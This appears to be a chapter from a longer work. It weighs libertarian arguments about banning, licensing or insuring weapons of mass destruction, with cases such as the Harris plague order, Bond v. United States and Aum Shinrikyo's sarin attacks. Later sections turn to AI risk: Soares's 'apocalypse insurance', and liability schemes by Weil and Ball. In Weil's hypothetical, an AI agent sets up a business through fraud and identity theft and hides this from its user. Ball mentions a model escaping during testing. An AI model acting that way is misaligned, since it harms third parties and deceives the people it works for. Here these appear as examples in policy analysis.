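The United States already had a law against biological weapons when Harris placed his order. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) describes the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which made it a crime to possess a germ or toxin for use as a weapon. Prosecutors had to prove that an owner's intentions were not peaceful before he could be punished, but the government needed only a warrant to seize the germs, and it could seek one whenever they had no apparent peaceful justification. This distinction is useful to a libertarian because removing a dangerous object protects the owner's neighbours, and also imprisoning him for having owned it makes them no safer.

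Congress responded to the Harris case in 1996 by telling the health department to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. From April 1997 laboratories had to register with the CDC before they could send or receive anything on its list. Burnham noted that Harris's order would now be a misdemeanour. But the rules did not cover possession. At a House Commerce subcommittee hearing in May 1999, *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), the chairman, Fred Upton, pointed out that the rules did not apply to anyone who had obtained a germ informally, cultured it from nature, or owned it before they took effect. About 120 facilities had registered, although officials had expected 200 to 300. Upton's colleague Thomas Bliley complained that even a convicted felon could lawfully keep anthrax or plague in his garage or basement without telling anyone.

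The 1996 rules suggest that a law against acquiring bombs, rather than owning them, would be hard to enforce. As Upton said, an agency could seldom prove that someone had broken the transfer rules unless it caught him during a transfer. A ban on possession is easier to enforce because the evidence is still there when the police arrive.

Burnham gave the subcommittee several cases in which the law had depended on proof of intent. In 1995 four members of an anti-government group called the Patriots Council made the poison ricin and planned to kill a US marshal with it. The FBI discovered and proved the plan, and a court convicted them. That year Canadian customs officers stopped Thomas Lavy, who was driving from Alaska with guns, $98,000 in cash, white supremacist literature and a container of ricin. Lavy had made no clear threat, and Burnham said that possessing the ricin was not in itself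 a crime. American agents arrested him anyway, and he killed himself in custody before his case came to court.

Libertarians need no special law to punish the four plotters, who had agreed to murder a particular man. Lavy's case is harder. James Reynolds of the Justice Department told the House Committee on Commerce that once someone has made a biological weapon, or is making one, it may be too late to prevent an attack. He wanted police to be able to step in earlier. This argument, that waiting may leave no one able to respond, is stronger for a contagious disease than for ricin, which does not spread from person to person.

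Congress acted only after an attack in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax and five people died, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts. Within weeks, the USA PATRIOT Act created a new offence. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly possesses a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not "reasonably justified" by research, protection or another peaceful purpose now faces up to ten years in prison. The offence does not cover uncollected germs in their natural surroundings, so a farmer can legally own a field with anthrax in the soil. A 2002 law added controls on the listed agents as materials. It required laboratories to register the agents they possessed and the FBI to check the background of everyone who worked with them.

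Harris would probably break the present law on every count, because keeping plague bacteria in a glove compartment is hard to justify as research. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters, but he killed himself in 2008 before anyone charged him, and some scientists have doubted the evidence. If the FBI was right, though, a ban on possessing anthrax without a peaceful reason would not have stopped the attacker, because he worked for the government and had a good peaceful reason to keep it.

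### Uranium and plutonium as government property

Congress had gone much further with nuclear materials. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. No private person could own any for any purpose, and the government had to pay just compensation to anyone who lost an interest in it. People could still own uranium ore, but once it had been mined, nobody could transfer more than a trivial amount without a licence.

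Freiman's Bobby would have broken this law long before he had a bomb to display as a trophy. The law also deals with the Blocks' puzzle about the distant trigger, because it controls fissile material, which every nuclear bomb requires and hardly anyone needs at home. A person can keep as much copper as he likes, and the distance between his trigger and the bomb doesn't matter if the bomb contains no fissile material.

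A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let licensed companies build reactors and use nuclear fuel, but the government still owned the fuel. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of 1964 then let them own it. They still had to account for the material, guard it and admit inspectors, and private ownership of an atomic weapon remained illegal.

By libertarian standards the 1946 law went too far, even if plutonium is too dangerous to sell freely. The safety of people living near a reactor depends on who holds the fuel and how well they guard it, not on whether the government owns it. The 1964 law dropped public ownership but kept the controls on possession. A defender of the minimal state can therefore oppose the government's monopoly on nuclear fuel and still want anyone who handles it to have a licence.

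### The purpose test and the goldfish

A ban modelled on the 1946 law would make little sense for substances that many people need. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In its first article, which the National Research Council quotes, states promise to keep germs and toxins only in kinds and amounts that suit protection against disease or some other peaceful purpose. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States joined in 1997, applies much the same test to any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, and it accepts industry, farming, research and medicine as peaceful purposes. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine because it treats a lot of water. If the owner of a small swimming pool kept as much, the quantity would be evidence against him even if nobody knew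 his intentions.

The treaties classify a substance by what its present holder is doing with it. This works better than the Blocks' test, which separates weapons from other dangerous things by what their designers intended. Nobody designed plague, so the Blocks' test doesn't clearly classify Harris's vials. It also handles chlorine poorly, since a chemist may have made it for swimming pools before someone else decided to gas people with it.

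But almost anything can hurt someone, and in 2014 the US Supreme Court had to decide how far the test reached. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole one toxic chemical from her employer and bought another online. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread them on the car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. The chemicals were easy to see, and the friend touched them only once, when she slightly burned her thumb and rinsed it under the tap. The friend complained repeatedly to the local police, who did nothing. Postal inspectors then installed cameras and caught Bond.

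Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. Congress had passed a statute in 1998 to carry out the treaty. Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) quotes the statute's definition, under which a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for a purpose not prohibited". Revenge is not a permitted purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the court sentenced her to six years in prison.

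All nine justices voted to reverse her conviction, but they disagreed about why. In *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of them that no ordinary speaker would call Bond's chemicals a chemical weapon. The American states normally deal with local assaults, and he would not assume that Congress meant to take over that job unless it clearly said so. He warned that the prosecutors' reading would cover the detergent under the kitchen sink, and that a parent who considered poisoning a goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. But he added that Bond's chemicals might count as weapons if someone used them to poison a city's water.

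Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond because she met its own definition. He would have freed her because he thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish what she did, a question Roberts left open. Scalia complained that after the ruling people could not know whether they were committing a felony without weighing all the circumstances. Under the ruling, he said, household detergent was apparently not a weapon, but he asked whether that would change if someone put it in a neighbourhood water fountain.

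A libertarian can readily accept punishing Bond, who attacked her friend and would be guilty of assault in any minimal state. The case of the parent with the vinegar is more troubling. On the prosecutors' reading, he becomes a criminal when he first thinks of killing the fish, though the bottle is still in the cupboard and nobody is in any more danger than before. Rothbard's demand for an overt act protects people from this kind of law.

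Roberts's solution protects the parent, but Scalia is right that it leaves everyone else unsure what the law covers. Congress could instead have limited the offence to chemicals and amounts capable of killing many people. The purpose test would then apply only where the possible harm is large enough to justify it. Prosecutors had already come close to this rule in practice. Roberts noted that they had used the statute only a handful of times, mostly against terrorist plots or people with extremely dangerous substances.

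### Aum Shinrikyo and the cost of waiting

In the early 1990s a Japanese religious group called Aum Shinrikyo, led by Shoko Asahara, made the nerve agent sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. Japanese law forbade killing people with sarin but did not specifically forbid making or keeping it. Japan had signed but not yet ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The police therefore could not act against the weapon until somebody committed an ordinary crime, as would be the case under Rothbard's rule.

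On 27 June 1994 members of the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute that involved the group. Seven people died, and an eighth, who never recovered, died in 2008. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. That attack killed fourteen people, including a woman who died of its effects in 2020, and injured thousands.

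The group had left plenty of signs before the subway attack. In 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer working against the group, along with his wife and baby son, and one of the killers dropped an Aum badge in the family's flat. In July 1994 residents near the compound complained about foul fumes, and by November police chemists had found traces of sarin by-products in the soil there. A national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day 1995. In February members kidnapped a man in Tokyo, and the police at last prepared a large raid for 22 March. The group attacked the subway two days before the planned raid, hoping to disrupt the investigation.

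Aum had committed overt acts for years before the subway attack, so the attack does not simply refute Rothbard. His rule would have allowed the police to raid the compound over the Sakamoto murders or the Matsumoto attack as soon as they had the evidence. But the police were slow to solve even these crimes, which every legal system recognises. They also wrongly suspected Yoshiyuki Kono of the Matsumoto attack. He was a local resident who had called for help, and his wife became the eighth person to die from the attack. Rothbard insisted on a high standard of proof to protect innocent suspects like Kono.

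The traces in the soil are the best argument for a ban on possession. They indicated that someone at the compound had been making sarin, but that was not a crime, and the police still had to connect the group to the deaths in Matsumoto before they could arrest anyone for murder. Under a possession ban, the traces alone would have given the police evidence of a serious crime four months before the attack on Tokyo. Japan passed such a ban in April 1995.

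Aum's biological attacks are an even harder case for the rule of waiting for an overt act, because the rule works only if somebody notices the act. Bliley told the House Committee on Commerce that the group had tried to use anthrax and other biological agents against the public nine times before the subway attack. Each attempt was clearly an act of aggression by Rothbard's standard, but the attempts failed and the authorities did not recognise them for what they were.

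However, Aum gives less support to the argument that waiting leaves no one able to respond. Japan's courts survived the attacks and sentenced Asahara and twelve of his followers to death, and the government hanged them all in 2018. The group went bankrupt and could not pay its victims in full, but many ordinary murderers can't pay in full either. The death toll does not set sarin apart either, since one man with rifles killed about sixty people in Las Vegas in 2017. A libertarian who would ban sarin but allow rifles has to rely on the aiming test, which nerve gas fails on a crowded train.

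### Innocent owners, inspectors and licences

A ban on a material affects harmless owners and dangerous ones alike. This matters little for plutonium, which almost nobody has a private use for, but much more for germs, because most people who want them are trying to cure diseases. The purpose test is supposed to leave such people alone, but it did not protect Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003), his professor told him to clear out a freezer, and he kept two vials of animal tissue infected with anthrax. The samples posed no direct danger to health, though officials argued that someone could have grown anthrax from them. In 2002 federal prosecutors charged him with possessing the samples without justification. Many scientists thought he had done nothing wrong, and some moved to other research for fear of similar charges.

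Under the 1989 law prosecutors would have had to prove that Foral wanted a weapon, which they could hardly have done. Since 2001 an owner has needed a good purpose that a court finds reasonable, even if he means no harm. This is a large step by libertarian standards. It would have been better to use the power to seize germs without convicting anyone, so that officials could destroy the vials and let Foral go back to work.

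Nuclear material is easier to inspect than germs. Only a few sites handle it in quantity, and inspectors can measure it and compare the result with the records. Measuring bacteria is much less informative, because a thief can take a small sample without leaving a noticeable gap. Controls on germs therefore depend on checking people. At the 1999 hearing, Bart Stupak said that treating disease laboratories like nuclear weapons laboratories would mean layers of guards, security clearances for staff, no foreign workers, and shipments that could take months to arrange. Nuclear security on this scale had cost billions of dollars, and he feared that laboratories would give up the research. Infectious diseases were killing over 100,000 Americans a year, so abandoning research could easily lead to more deaths than the controls prevented.

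If the police enforce the purpose test only when they have grounds for suspicion, they may not need inspectors, but they depend on luck, as they did when Harris telephoned his supplier. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires governments to report on their chemicals and accept inspections by an international organisation in The Hague. Checking a purpose is also more intrusive than measuring a material, because an inspector has to understand a factory's business to judge whether it has a lawful use for its chemicals. A libertarian who prefers the purpose test because it leaves more people free must accept either that many attacks will not be detected in time or that officials will inspect a good deal of lawful work.

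Licences are a further problem because they require a person to ask permission before he has done anything wrong. Rothbard could not accept this, since running a laboratory without a licence is not an attack on anyone. Nozick's theory leaves more room for licences. If a state may ban an activity because it is too risky for the neighbours, it can hardly wrong anyone by allowing the activity on condition that he makes it safe. For plutonium and the most dangerous germs, requiring a licence is a milder restriction than the ban it replaces.

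That argument covers only conditions that reduce the risk, as guards, locks and training clearly do. The American rules also exclude whole classes of "restricted persons", as NIH's *USA Patriot Act* calls them, including people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and citizens of certain countries. Some of them may be dangerous, but a theory built on individual rights should require evidence about the particular person. Staff of the White House Domestic Policy Council (1999) had also worried that employers would find the extra background checks too burdensome and reject applicants they could legally hire.

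Registration is easier to defend. The American Society for Microbiology, whose members would have to do the paperwork, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that it supported registering every facility that held the listed agents, as long as the rules did not hinder research. The rules would still cost money, and Nozick thought that people who gain safety from a restriction should compensate those whom it seriously disadvantages. On that view, the public might have to help a vaccine laboratory pay for new locks, but it would not have to compensate Harris for losing his plague bacteria.

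Anarcho-capitalists would leave control of dangerous organisms to suppliers, and the Harris case partly supports them. An employee of a private company raised the alarm, and The Spokesman-Review reported that the World Federation of Culture Collections later urged the world's 450 repositories to track dangerous organisms voluntarily. But the same company had already mailed the plague bacteria to Harris, who had used a false letterhead. A repository that ignored the federation's advice could also sell to customers the others turned away, and the people those customers endangered would have no contract with it.

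## Insurance instead of a ban: private defence firms and AI developers

A society without a state has no government to ban private weapons of mass destruction. Anarcho-capitalists expect insurance companies to deal with these weapons by refusing to cover their owners, and landowners by refusing to let the owners onto their land. In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares applied similar reasoning to companies that build AI. He argued that a company that endangers everyone should pay everyone for the risk, and stop if it can't afford to.

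### What insurers would charge for a bomb

The German economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, following Rothbard, thinks insurers are the firms most likely to sell protection where there is no state. In *The Private Production of Defense*, available online from The Voluntaryist, he argues that they have a financial interest in protecting property well, because doing so reduces the claims they pay.

Hoppe does not expect private defence firms to disarm their customers. In a passage quoted in Watner's *From Slingshot to Nukes*, he says a private law society would have no restrictions on firearms or other weapons. He expects insurers to offer lower premiums to customers with certified training in handling arms, much as they now do for people who install burglar alarms. He thinks governments disarm people because unarmed people are safer to tax.

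The American economist Robert Murphy defends a right to stockpile atomic weapons in a basement, though he admits in *Chaos Theory* (2010) to feeling "a bit silly" doing so. In the society he imagines, people deal with one another under contracts that fix the damages for theft, injury and killing. Few people could pay such sums themselves, so insurers guarantee them. If the damages for a killing are $10 million and a client has a one in a million chance of killing someone in the next year, covering him for that year costs about $10.

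An insurer offering these terms will want to know what weapons a client keeps. Ordinary guns might raise his premium slightly, or lower it if they discourage crime in the area. Murphy thinks probably no insurer would cover someone with a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

His own figures show why. Suppose that the collector's bomb would kill 50,000 people and has a one in a thousand chance of going off in any year. The expected damages are

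50,000 × $10 million × 1/1,000 = $500 million a year.

Even if the chance of a $500 billion loss is only one in a million each year, the expected loss is still $500,000 a year, and the insurer needs $500 billion in reserve to honour the policy.

Insurance is an attractive answer to the problem of the pistol and the bomb. The premium rises with the danger, so nobody has to decide where between the two ownership becomes a crime. Insurance also handles the case of Karen, who fears her neighbour's rifle, because an insurer that shared her fear and refused to cover rifle owners would lose them to a competitor.

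Murphy doubts that a person without a policy could get a full-time job, a bank loan or a credit card, and many shops and housing estates would turn him away. Landowners could also keep bombs out of whole districts by signing covenants, which are promises about the use of land that bind later buyers. Most owners would require visitors to accept arrest if a reputable arbitrator had found them guilty of a crime, so a fugitive would have few places to hide.

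### The owner who wants no insurance

Suppose that the collector is old, rich and solitary, owns his house outright, has a well and a cellar full of tinned food, and never means to work or borrow again. He bought the house before his neighbours proposed a covenant, and he refuses to sign one now. He isn't afraid of being sued either, because the only lawsuit that matters would follow an explosion that killed him. Murphy concedes that some people will go without insurance and that some of them will commit serious crimes, but he expects private detectives to catch them afterwards. That would work against a burglar, but not against the collector, because the explosion would kill the detectives too.

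Carl Watner, an American advocate of nonviolence, relies on the owner's responsibility alone. He wrote his essay in 2005 after watching Wayne LaPierre of the National Rifle Association and the gun control campaigner Rebecca Peters debate where to draw the line on weapons. Watner opposes drawing any line. He argues that a person who honestly makes or buys a nuclear weapon owns it as he would own a car, and is always responsible for how he uses it. Watner considers it irrelevant whether anyone could use such a weapon purely for defence, because a person can own something without ever using it. He also points out that nobody wants to outlaw trees, although a branch can be used as a threat.

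But liability can't cost a man more than he has. If the collector has $1 million, a one in a thousand chance of losing it costs him $1,000 a year on average, while the danger to his neighbours comes to $500 million. If he wants to die, even that small deterrent disappears. By contrast, a man who hits someone with a branch will normally survive to be held liable, and he can often pay the damages.

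Watner also discusses the newspaper columnist Vin Suprynowicz, who argues that individuals must already have had the right to own warheads, because the American government has them and can have only the powers the people gave it. Rothbard had used the same link between individuals and governments to argue the opposite, that neither may use such a weapon.

If the neighbours own every road around the collector's house, they could make their boycott much harsher by refusing him passage and starving him out without touching him. Libertarians disagree about whether anyone may enclose a person in this way, and doing so seems unwise when the person has a nuclear bomb.

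Murphy's account of national defence suggests a gentler method than a ban. He imagines a free society of ten million people whose insurers would owe $1 trillion after a foreign invasion. If the chance of invasion is 10 per cent each year, the insurers must collect $100 billion a year, or $10,000 per person. One company spends $40 billion a year on tanks and helicopters, which reduces the chance to 0.5 per cent and its expected claims to $5 billion. It can halve the premium and still make a profit. By the same logic, the companies that insure the city's buildings and people should offer to buy the collector's bomb at a good price.

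Offering to pay owners to dismantle their bombs would give anyone with the necessary skill a reason to build one and wait to be paid. Each insurer would also prefer to free ride by letting its rivals pay, because dismantling a bomb protects every building within range, whoever insures it.

David Friedman, himself an anarchist, titled a chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom* "National Defense: The Hard Problem". As Econlib recounts, he admits there that anarchists do not yet have a good solution. An army that keeps invaders out of a town also protects the residents who refused to pay for it. Disarming the collector presents the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, and a few large insurers could probably afford to do it alone, though it is less clear that they would have any right to.

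### Whether firms that disarm him have become a state

Rothbard's remedy for an outlaw protection firm, which EconLog (2009) quotes, does not fit the collector's case, because the outlaw firm has attacked other firms' clients and the collector has attacked nobody.

*Libertarian Law and Military Defense* (Murphy, 2017) makes this even harder for the neighbours. In the free society Murphy describes, the people who judge cases do not work for the firms that enforce the judgments. If Jones steals Smith's car, Smith must first get a ruling from a respected judge. He can then hire any enforcement firm to recover the car, and its employees will want to see the ruling, because without one they would look like thieves. Murphy refuses to suspend the non-aggression principle for the sake of safety, even in war. He argues that if judges may ignore it when foreigners threaten, they could also ignore it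 when terrorists have planted bombs around the city, and let the police threaten to kill the terrorists' families.

The collector therefore keeps his bomb unless a judge finds that owning it already violates someone's rights. Insurance makes it unnecessary to settle that question for most owners, but not for the few who can manage without insurance, who are also the people the neighbours have most reason to fear.

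The firms could break in, take the bomb and pay for it afterwards. Murphy expects most victims of a crime to settle for money, so the raid might cost the firms little more than the price of the bomb and a new door. This resembles Block's idea that rescuers may break the law if they accept the penalty, though the penalty here is much milder. But Karen's friends could take her neighbour's rifle on the same terms. If people may take whatever they are willing to pay for, owners are entitled to compensation but cannot refuse to give up their property.

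The firms might not want to disarm the collector. *Defending a Free Nation*, published by the anarchist think tank C4SS, argues that competing protection agencies would keep the peace because an agency that prefers war to arbitration would have to keep raising its premiums and so lose customers. The same incentive would protect the collector, since storming the house of a man who can destroy the city would be among the most expensive operations an agency could undertake.

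Suppose they succeed anyway, and then announce that nobody in the region may own such a bomb and that no firm may protect anyone who does. Murphy's critics say his insurers would become a state, and he replies that they could neither tax people nor monopolise their business. By that standard a single raid does not create a state, but a permanent rule enforced on people who never agreed to it comes much closer. Such a rule resembles what Nozick's dominant firm does when it forbids rivals to use risky methods. The economists Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter, whom Murphy lists among the sceptics, think that firms able to cooperate against outlaws could also collude against their customers.

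Anarcho-capitalists can fairly say that the firms still don't tax anyone, which is a real difference if taxation is theft. But the weapons collector loses his bomb either way. Firms that seize it need the same justification as a minimal state's police, and Rothbard would not let either justify the seizure by the risk the bomb poses.

### Apocalypse insurance

Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wants governments to halt its development, and he wrote partly to answer the charge that this contradicts a belief in free markets. He points out that if a neighbour's factory covers a child's bedroom in lead dust, many libertarians would make the owner pay for the damage. The owner then has to take into account the harm he had been imposing on others, which economists call an externality.

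Some people can cause more damage than they can pay for. Insurance solves this when the accidents are independent. If a hundred equally wealthy people each have a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, each can contribute a tenth of their wealth, and the pool will cover the one expected accident. Soares thinks people who take large risks with others' lives without such cover are stealing from them, because they keep the profits if things go well and leave others with the losses if they don't. Nozick also considered whether people may run risks of harm they could not afford to compensate.

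Ordinary insurance would be useless against human extinction. An insurer would sell a policy for almost nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore wants the developer to obtain the consent of the people it endangers by paying them in advance. He accepts that airlines might owe something similar to the people beneath their routes, but the sums would be tiny. A developer could pay partly with a share of its future profits, and it would have to stop if it could not raise the money.

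Suppose a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when deciding how much to spend on preventing small risks of death. Eight billion lives are then worth $80 quadrillion, and the price of endangering them depends on the chance that the AI kills everyone.

| Chance that everyone dies | Total payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion | $10 |
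| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $8 quadrillion | $1 million |

The $10 in the top row is the same sum that Murphy's insurer charges an ordinary client, but the developer owes it to each person on Earth, which comes to about $80 billion. A very large company might raise that much, but nobody could raise $80 trillion, about two-thirds of what the world produces in a year.

Critics raised many objections, and some doubted that the proposal was libertarian. One quoted Rothbard's rule that force may be used only against an immediate and direct threat, and noted that Block accepts both aircraft overhead and nuclear power. Another libertarian had suggested that people who fear falling aircraft should move somewhere safer. Nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet, but Rothbard's rule applies even to dangers that people cannot escape.

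A defender of Soares replied with the example of a man who stacks dynamite along his neighbour's fence. The man stays on his own land, says he likes how the dynamite looks, and refuses to use a replica because it wouldn't look authentic. The defender argued that the neighbour may surely stop him before he lights the fuse. The same might apply to a well-meaning man who builds a nuclear reactor at home and overestimates his competence. The defender conceded that people agree much less about the dangers of AI than about those of reactors.

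Other critics feared that anyone who wanted to restrict a neighbour could invent an externality. For example, a preacher could demand payment from gay couples for the risk that God will send a hurricane. The reply was that courts must decide which causes are real, as they already do in disputes over pollution. That works when courts have evidence, but an AI that kills everyone has never existed, so a court would have to choose between experts' predictions.

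Consent is also a problem. One objector said he would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he already had $50 million. If the developer needs everyone's agreement, a single rich person can stop it. If it only has to pay a standard price, it risks the lives of people who refused. The Blocks' collector would face the same choice if he tried to buy his neighbours' permission.

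The most damaging objection concerned payment out of future profits. Suppose a company planned to keep 10 per cent of the wealth that a superhuman AI created and leave the rest to humanity. It could offer to keep 9 per cent instead, and claim that the extra 1 per cent for humanity was worth far more than any premium. The company would then carry on as before without having paid any money. But having to pay in cash might block a project with a small chance of disaster and an excellent chance of making everyone's life far better.

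Soares agreed that he had left the details open. He was defending the principle that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for it is a kind of theft, and did not claim to have a workable policy. He would rather decent companies refused to trade with a developer that didn't pay than have anyone use force. But he doubts the world can organise such a boycott, so he supports a shutdown enforced by an alliance of governments as a last resort. One critic had asked who would jail a researcher who declined to buy the insurance, and whether that body would be a state under another name, and for practical purposes Soares concedes the point.

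### Who decides how large the risk is

The principle may be sound, but what developers would pay depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of catastrophe. A critic of Soares cited forecasters with good records who put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38 per cent. He valued the world at twenty years of its output and spread the payments over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. By the same method, anyone with a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, which he found absurd. Soares claims that 93 per cent of the people working on the problem see at least a 10 per cent chance that AI destroys much of the value of the future. That outcome is not quite the same as an apocalypse before 2100, and people who work on a danger probably chose the work because they take it seriously.

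Insurers normally learn the probability of a disaster from experience. Murphy compares a cheap bridge that has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a yearly earthquake with a more expensive one that has a 1 per cent chance. Anyone can check those figures after enough earthquakes, but nobody can collect similar statistics on disasters that would end the world.

Soares suggests prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price reflects their combined estimate. But nobody can collect winnings on human extinction, so the price of a bet on it will be too low. One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares now heads, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survived until 2030. But this bet is also a loan at about 5.5 per cent interest a year, so its terms depend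 as much on the two men's views of borrowing as on how likely they thought the world was to end.

Competition between insurers would not produce an honest estimate of the risk either. An ordinary insurer that underestimates a danger loses money when the claims arrive. With apocalypse insurance, the developer pays beforehand and there are never any claims, so an insurer that set the risk far too low would attract every customer and lose nothing. Some authority would therefore have to impose the estimate. If it chose one in a million, rich companies could continue, but if it chose one in a thousand, they would all have to stop, so the authority could in effect ban AI by choosing a high enough figure.

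Making a developer pay for harm after it happens cannot work for extinction, and it also fails when the harm is larger than the company. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can earn $50 billion by releasing a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, twice the profit. But the firm cannot lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion, and it expects to make money by going ahead. Its shareholders have even less to fear, because limited liability prevents the victims from pursuing them for the rest.

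### Making developers pay

Most possible harms from AI are much smaller than that, and courts could make a solvent company pay for them. In *The case for AI liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that courts should usually do so under strict liability. He was answering Kevin Frazier, who supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state regulation of AI.

Weil thinks the main advantage of liability is that nobody has to agree in advance on the size of the risk. A company that thinks its model is safe can release it and will pay only if it turns out to be wrong. He thinks ordinary negligence law is too weak for this. When the driver of a heavy car kills a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether he should have bought a lighter car. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI company followed the usual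 safety practices, but probably not whether it should have built such a powerful system. Under strict liability, the company has to consider that question itself, because it pays for the harm whatever precautions it took.

Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for a narrower problem. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user, who has no reason to suspect anything. Under existing law, the victims may get nothing unless they can show which precaution the developer should have taken. To make the developer pay under the bill, they would need to prove only that the agent's conduct would be a wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended it or could have foreseen it.

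A libertarian should find this bill fairly easy to accept. The usual objection to suing a manufacturer is that the criminal chose to commit the crime, so the maker of a kitchen knife should not be liable for a murder. In Weil's example no human made such a choice. Somebody has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer to place it on the company that built and sold the agent than on the people whose identities it stole.

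But Weil's method depends on a victim who can sue and a company that can pay. He tried to solve this problem in a 2024 paper, which proposes extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was also risking a catastrophe. If a model caused $1 million of damage but might have caused far more, its developer would owe much more than $1 million. The company would therefore pay while it still has money and the victims are alive. However, the jury would have to decide how close the accident came to catastrophe, which requires the kind of risk estimate that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

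### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) would protect developers from many of the lawsuits that people like Weil want to encourage. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, accepts that a company should pay if its data centre explodes, or if a model escapes during testing and defrauds people, but he objects to making it pay when its customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody thinks an electricity supplier should be held responsible for what criminals do with its power.

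Ball illustrates this with a story about an ape who finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and starts selling the water. He argues that nobody would stay in that business for long if the seller had to pay for every harm that intelligent creatures ever caused. He also expects lawyers to pursue whichever company is richest. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran on models from the Chinese company Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic, and he thinks anyone it injured would find Anthropic the easiest target. He cites estimates that only about half the money paid in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85 per cent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

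Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private certifiers, each of which writes safety standards and audits developers once a year. Joining one is voluntary. Developers that earn a certificate cannot be sued for harm that others cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission can cancel a certifier's licence if it does its job badly, and all its clients then lose their protection at once. Ball would also consider limiting the protection to harms below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage.

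Ball's certifiers have a similar role to the insurers in Murphy's account of airline safety, who inspect aircraft because they must pay for crashes. But a certifier that approves a dangerous model doesn't pay for the harm. It may lose its licence, while the people the model injures lose their right to sue the developer. Losing that right wrongs them if the developer shares the blame with the person who misused the model, because the state is then cancelling compensation they are owed without their consent. If the person who misused the model is solely to blame, the victims had no claim against the developer to lose.

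Ball and Weil disagree less about the agent that steals identities, because its user did not misuse it and so Ball's protection would not obviously cover the developer. They disagree directly about a criminal who deliberately asks a model for help. Ball is right that an unlimited duty to pay in that case would be hard to insure. He recalls that in the 1980s unpredictable lawsuits left American vaccine makers and day-care centres struggling to find insurance. But the use of a closed model is easier to supervise than the use of electricity, and protecting the developer from lawsuits removes one of its reasons to look for misuse, so the certifier's rules would have to supply another.

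Ball's offer of legal protection also attracts only companies with something to lose in court. A small laboratory with few assets and a dangerous model gains little from that protection, so it can ignore both the certifier and the lawsuits, much as the solitary collector ignores insurers. Ball thinks even free societies may restrict technologies that could enable a catastrophe, but his scheme does not force such a laboratory to do anything.

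California has since adopted part of this idea without Ball's central bargain. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who said that the industry cannot "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813 lets the state recognise qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although the CBS headline suggests they do. If someone later sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the court may count it in the developer's favour but the victim can still win.

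For a libertarian this is better than a complete shield, because injured people keep their claims. AB 1405 is harder to defend because, from 2029, it requires anyone who sells an audit of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law to register first, even though an unregistered auditor endangers nobody directly. Murphy would leave customers and insurers to find out which auditors are competent.

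In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom asked officials to consider stronger measures. They must report by 16 November on whether auditors should work inside the leading AI companies and whether those companies' models should have a government-verified "kill switch". Both measures would restrict a developer before it had harmed anyone, and the state could impose them on a company that refused, which an insurer or one of Ball's certifiers could not do.

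## Publishing the weights of a capable AI model

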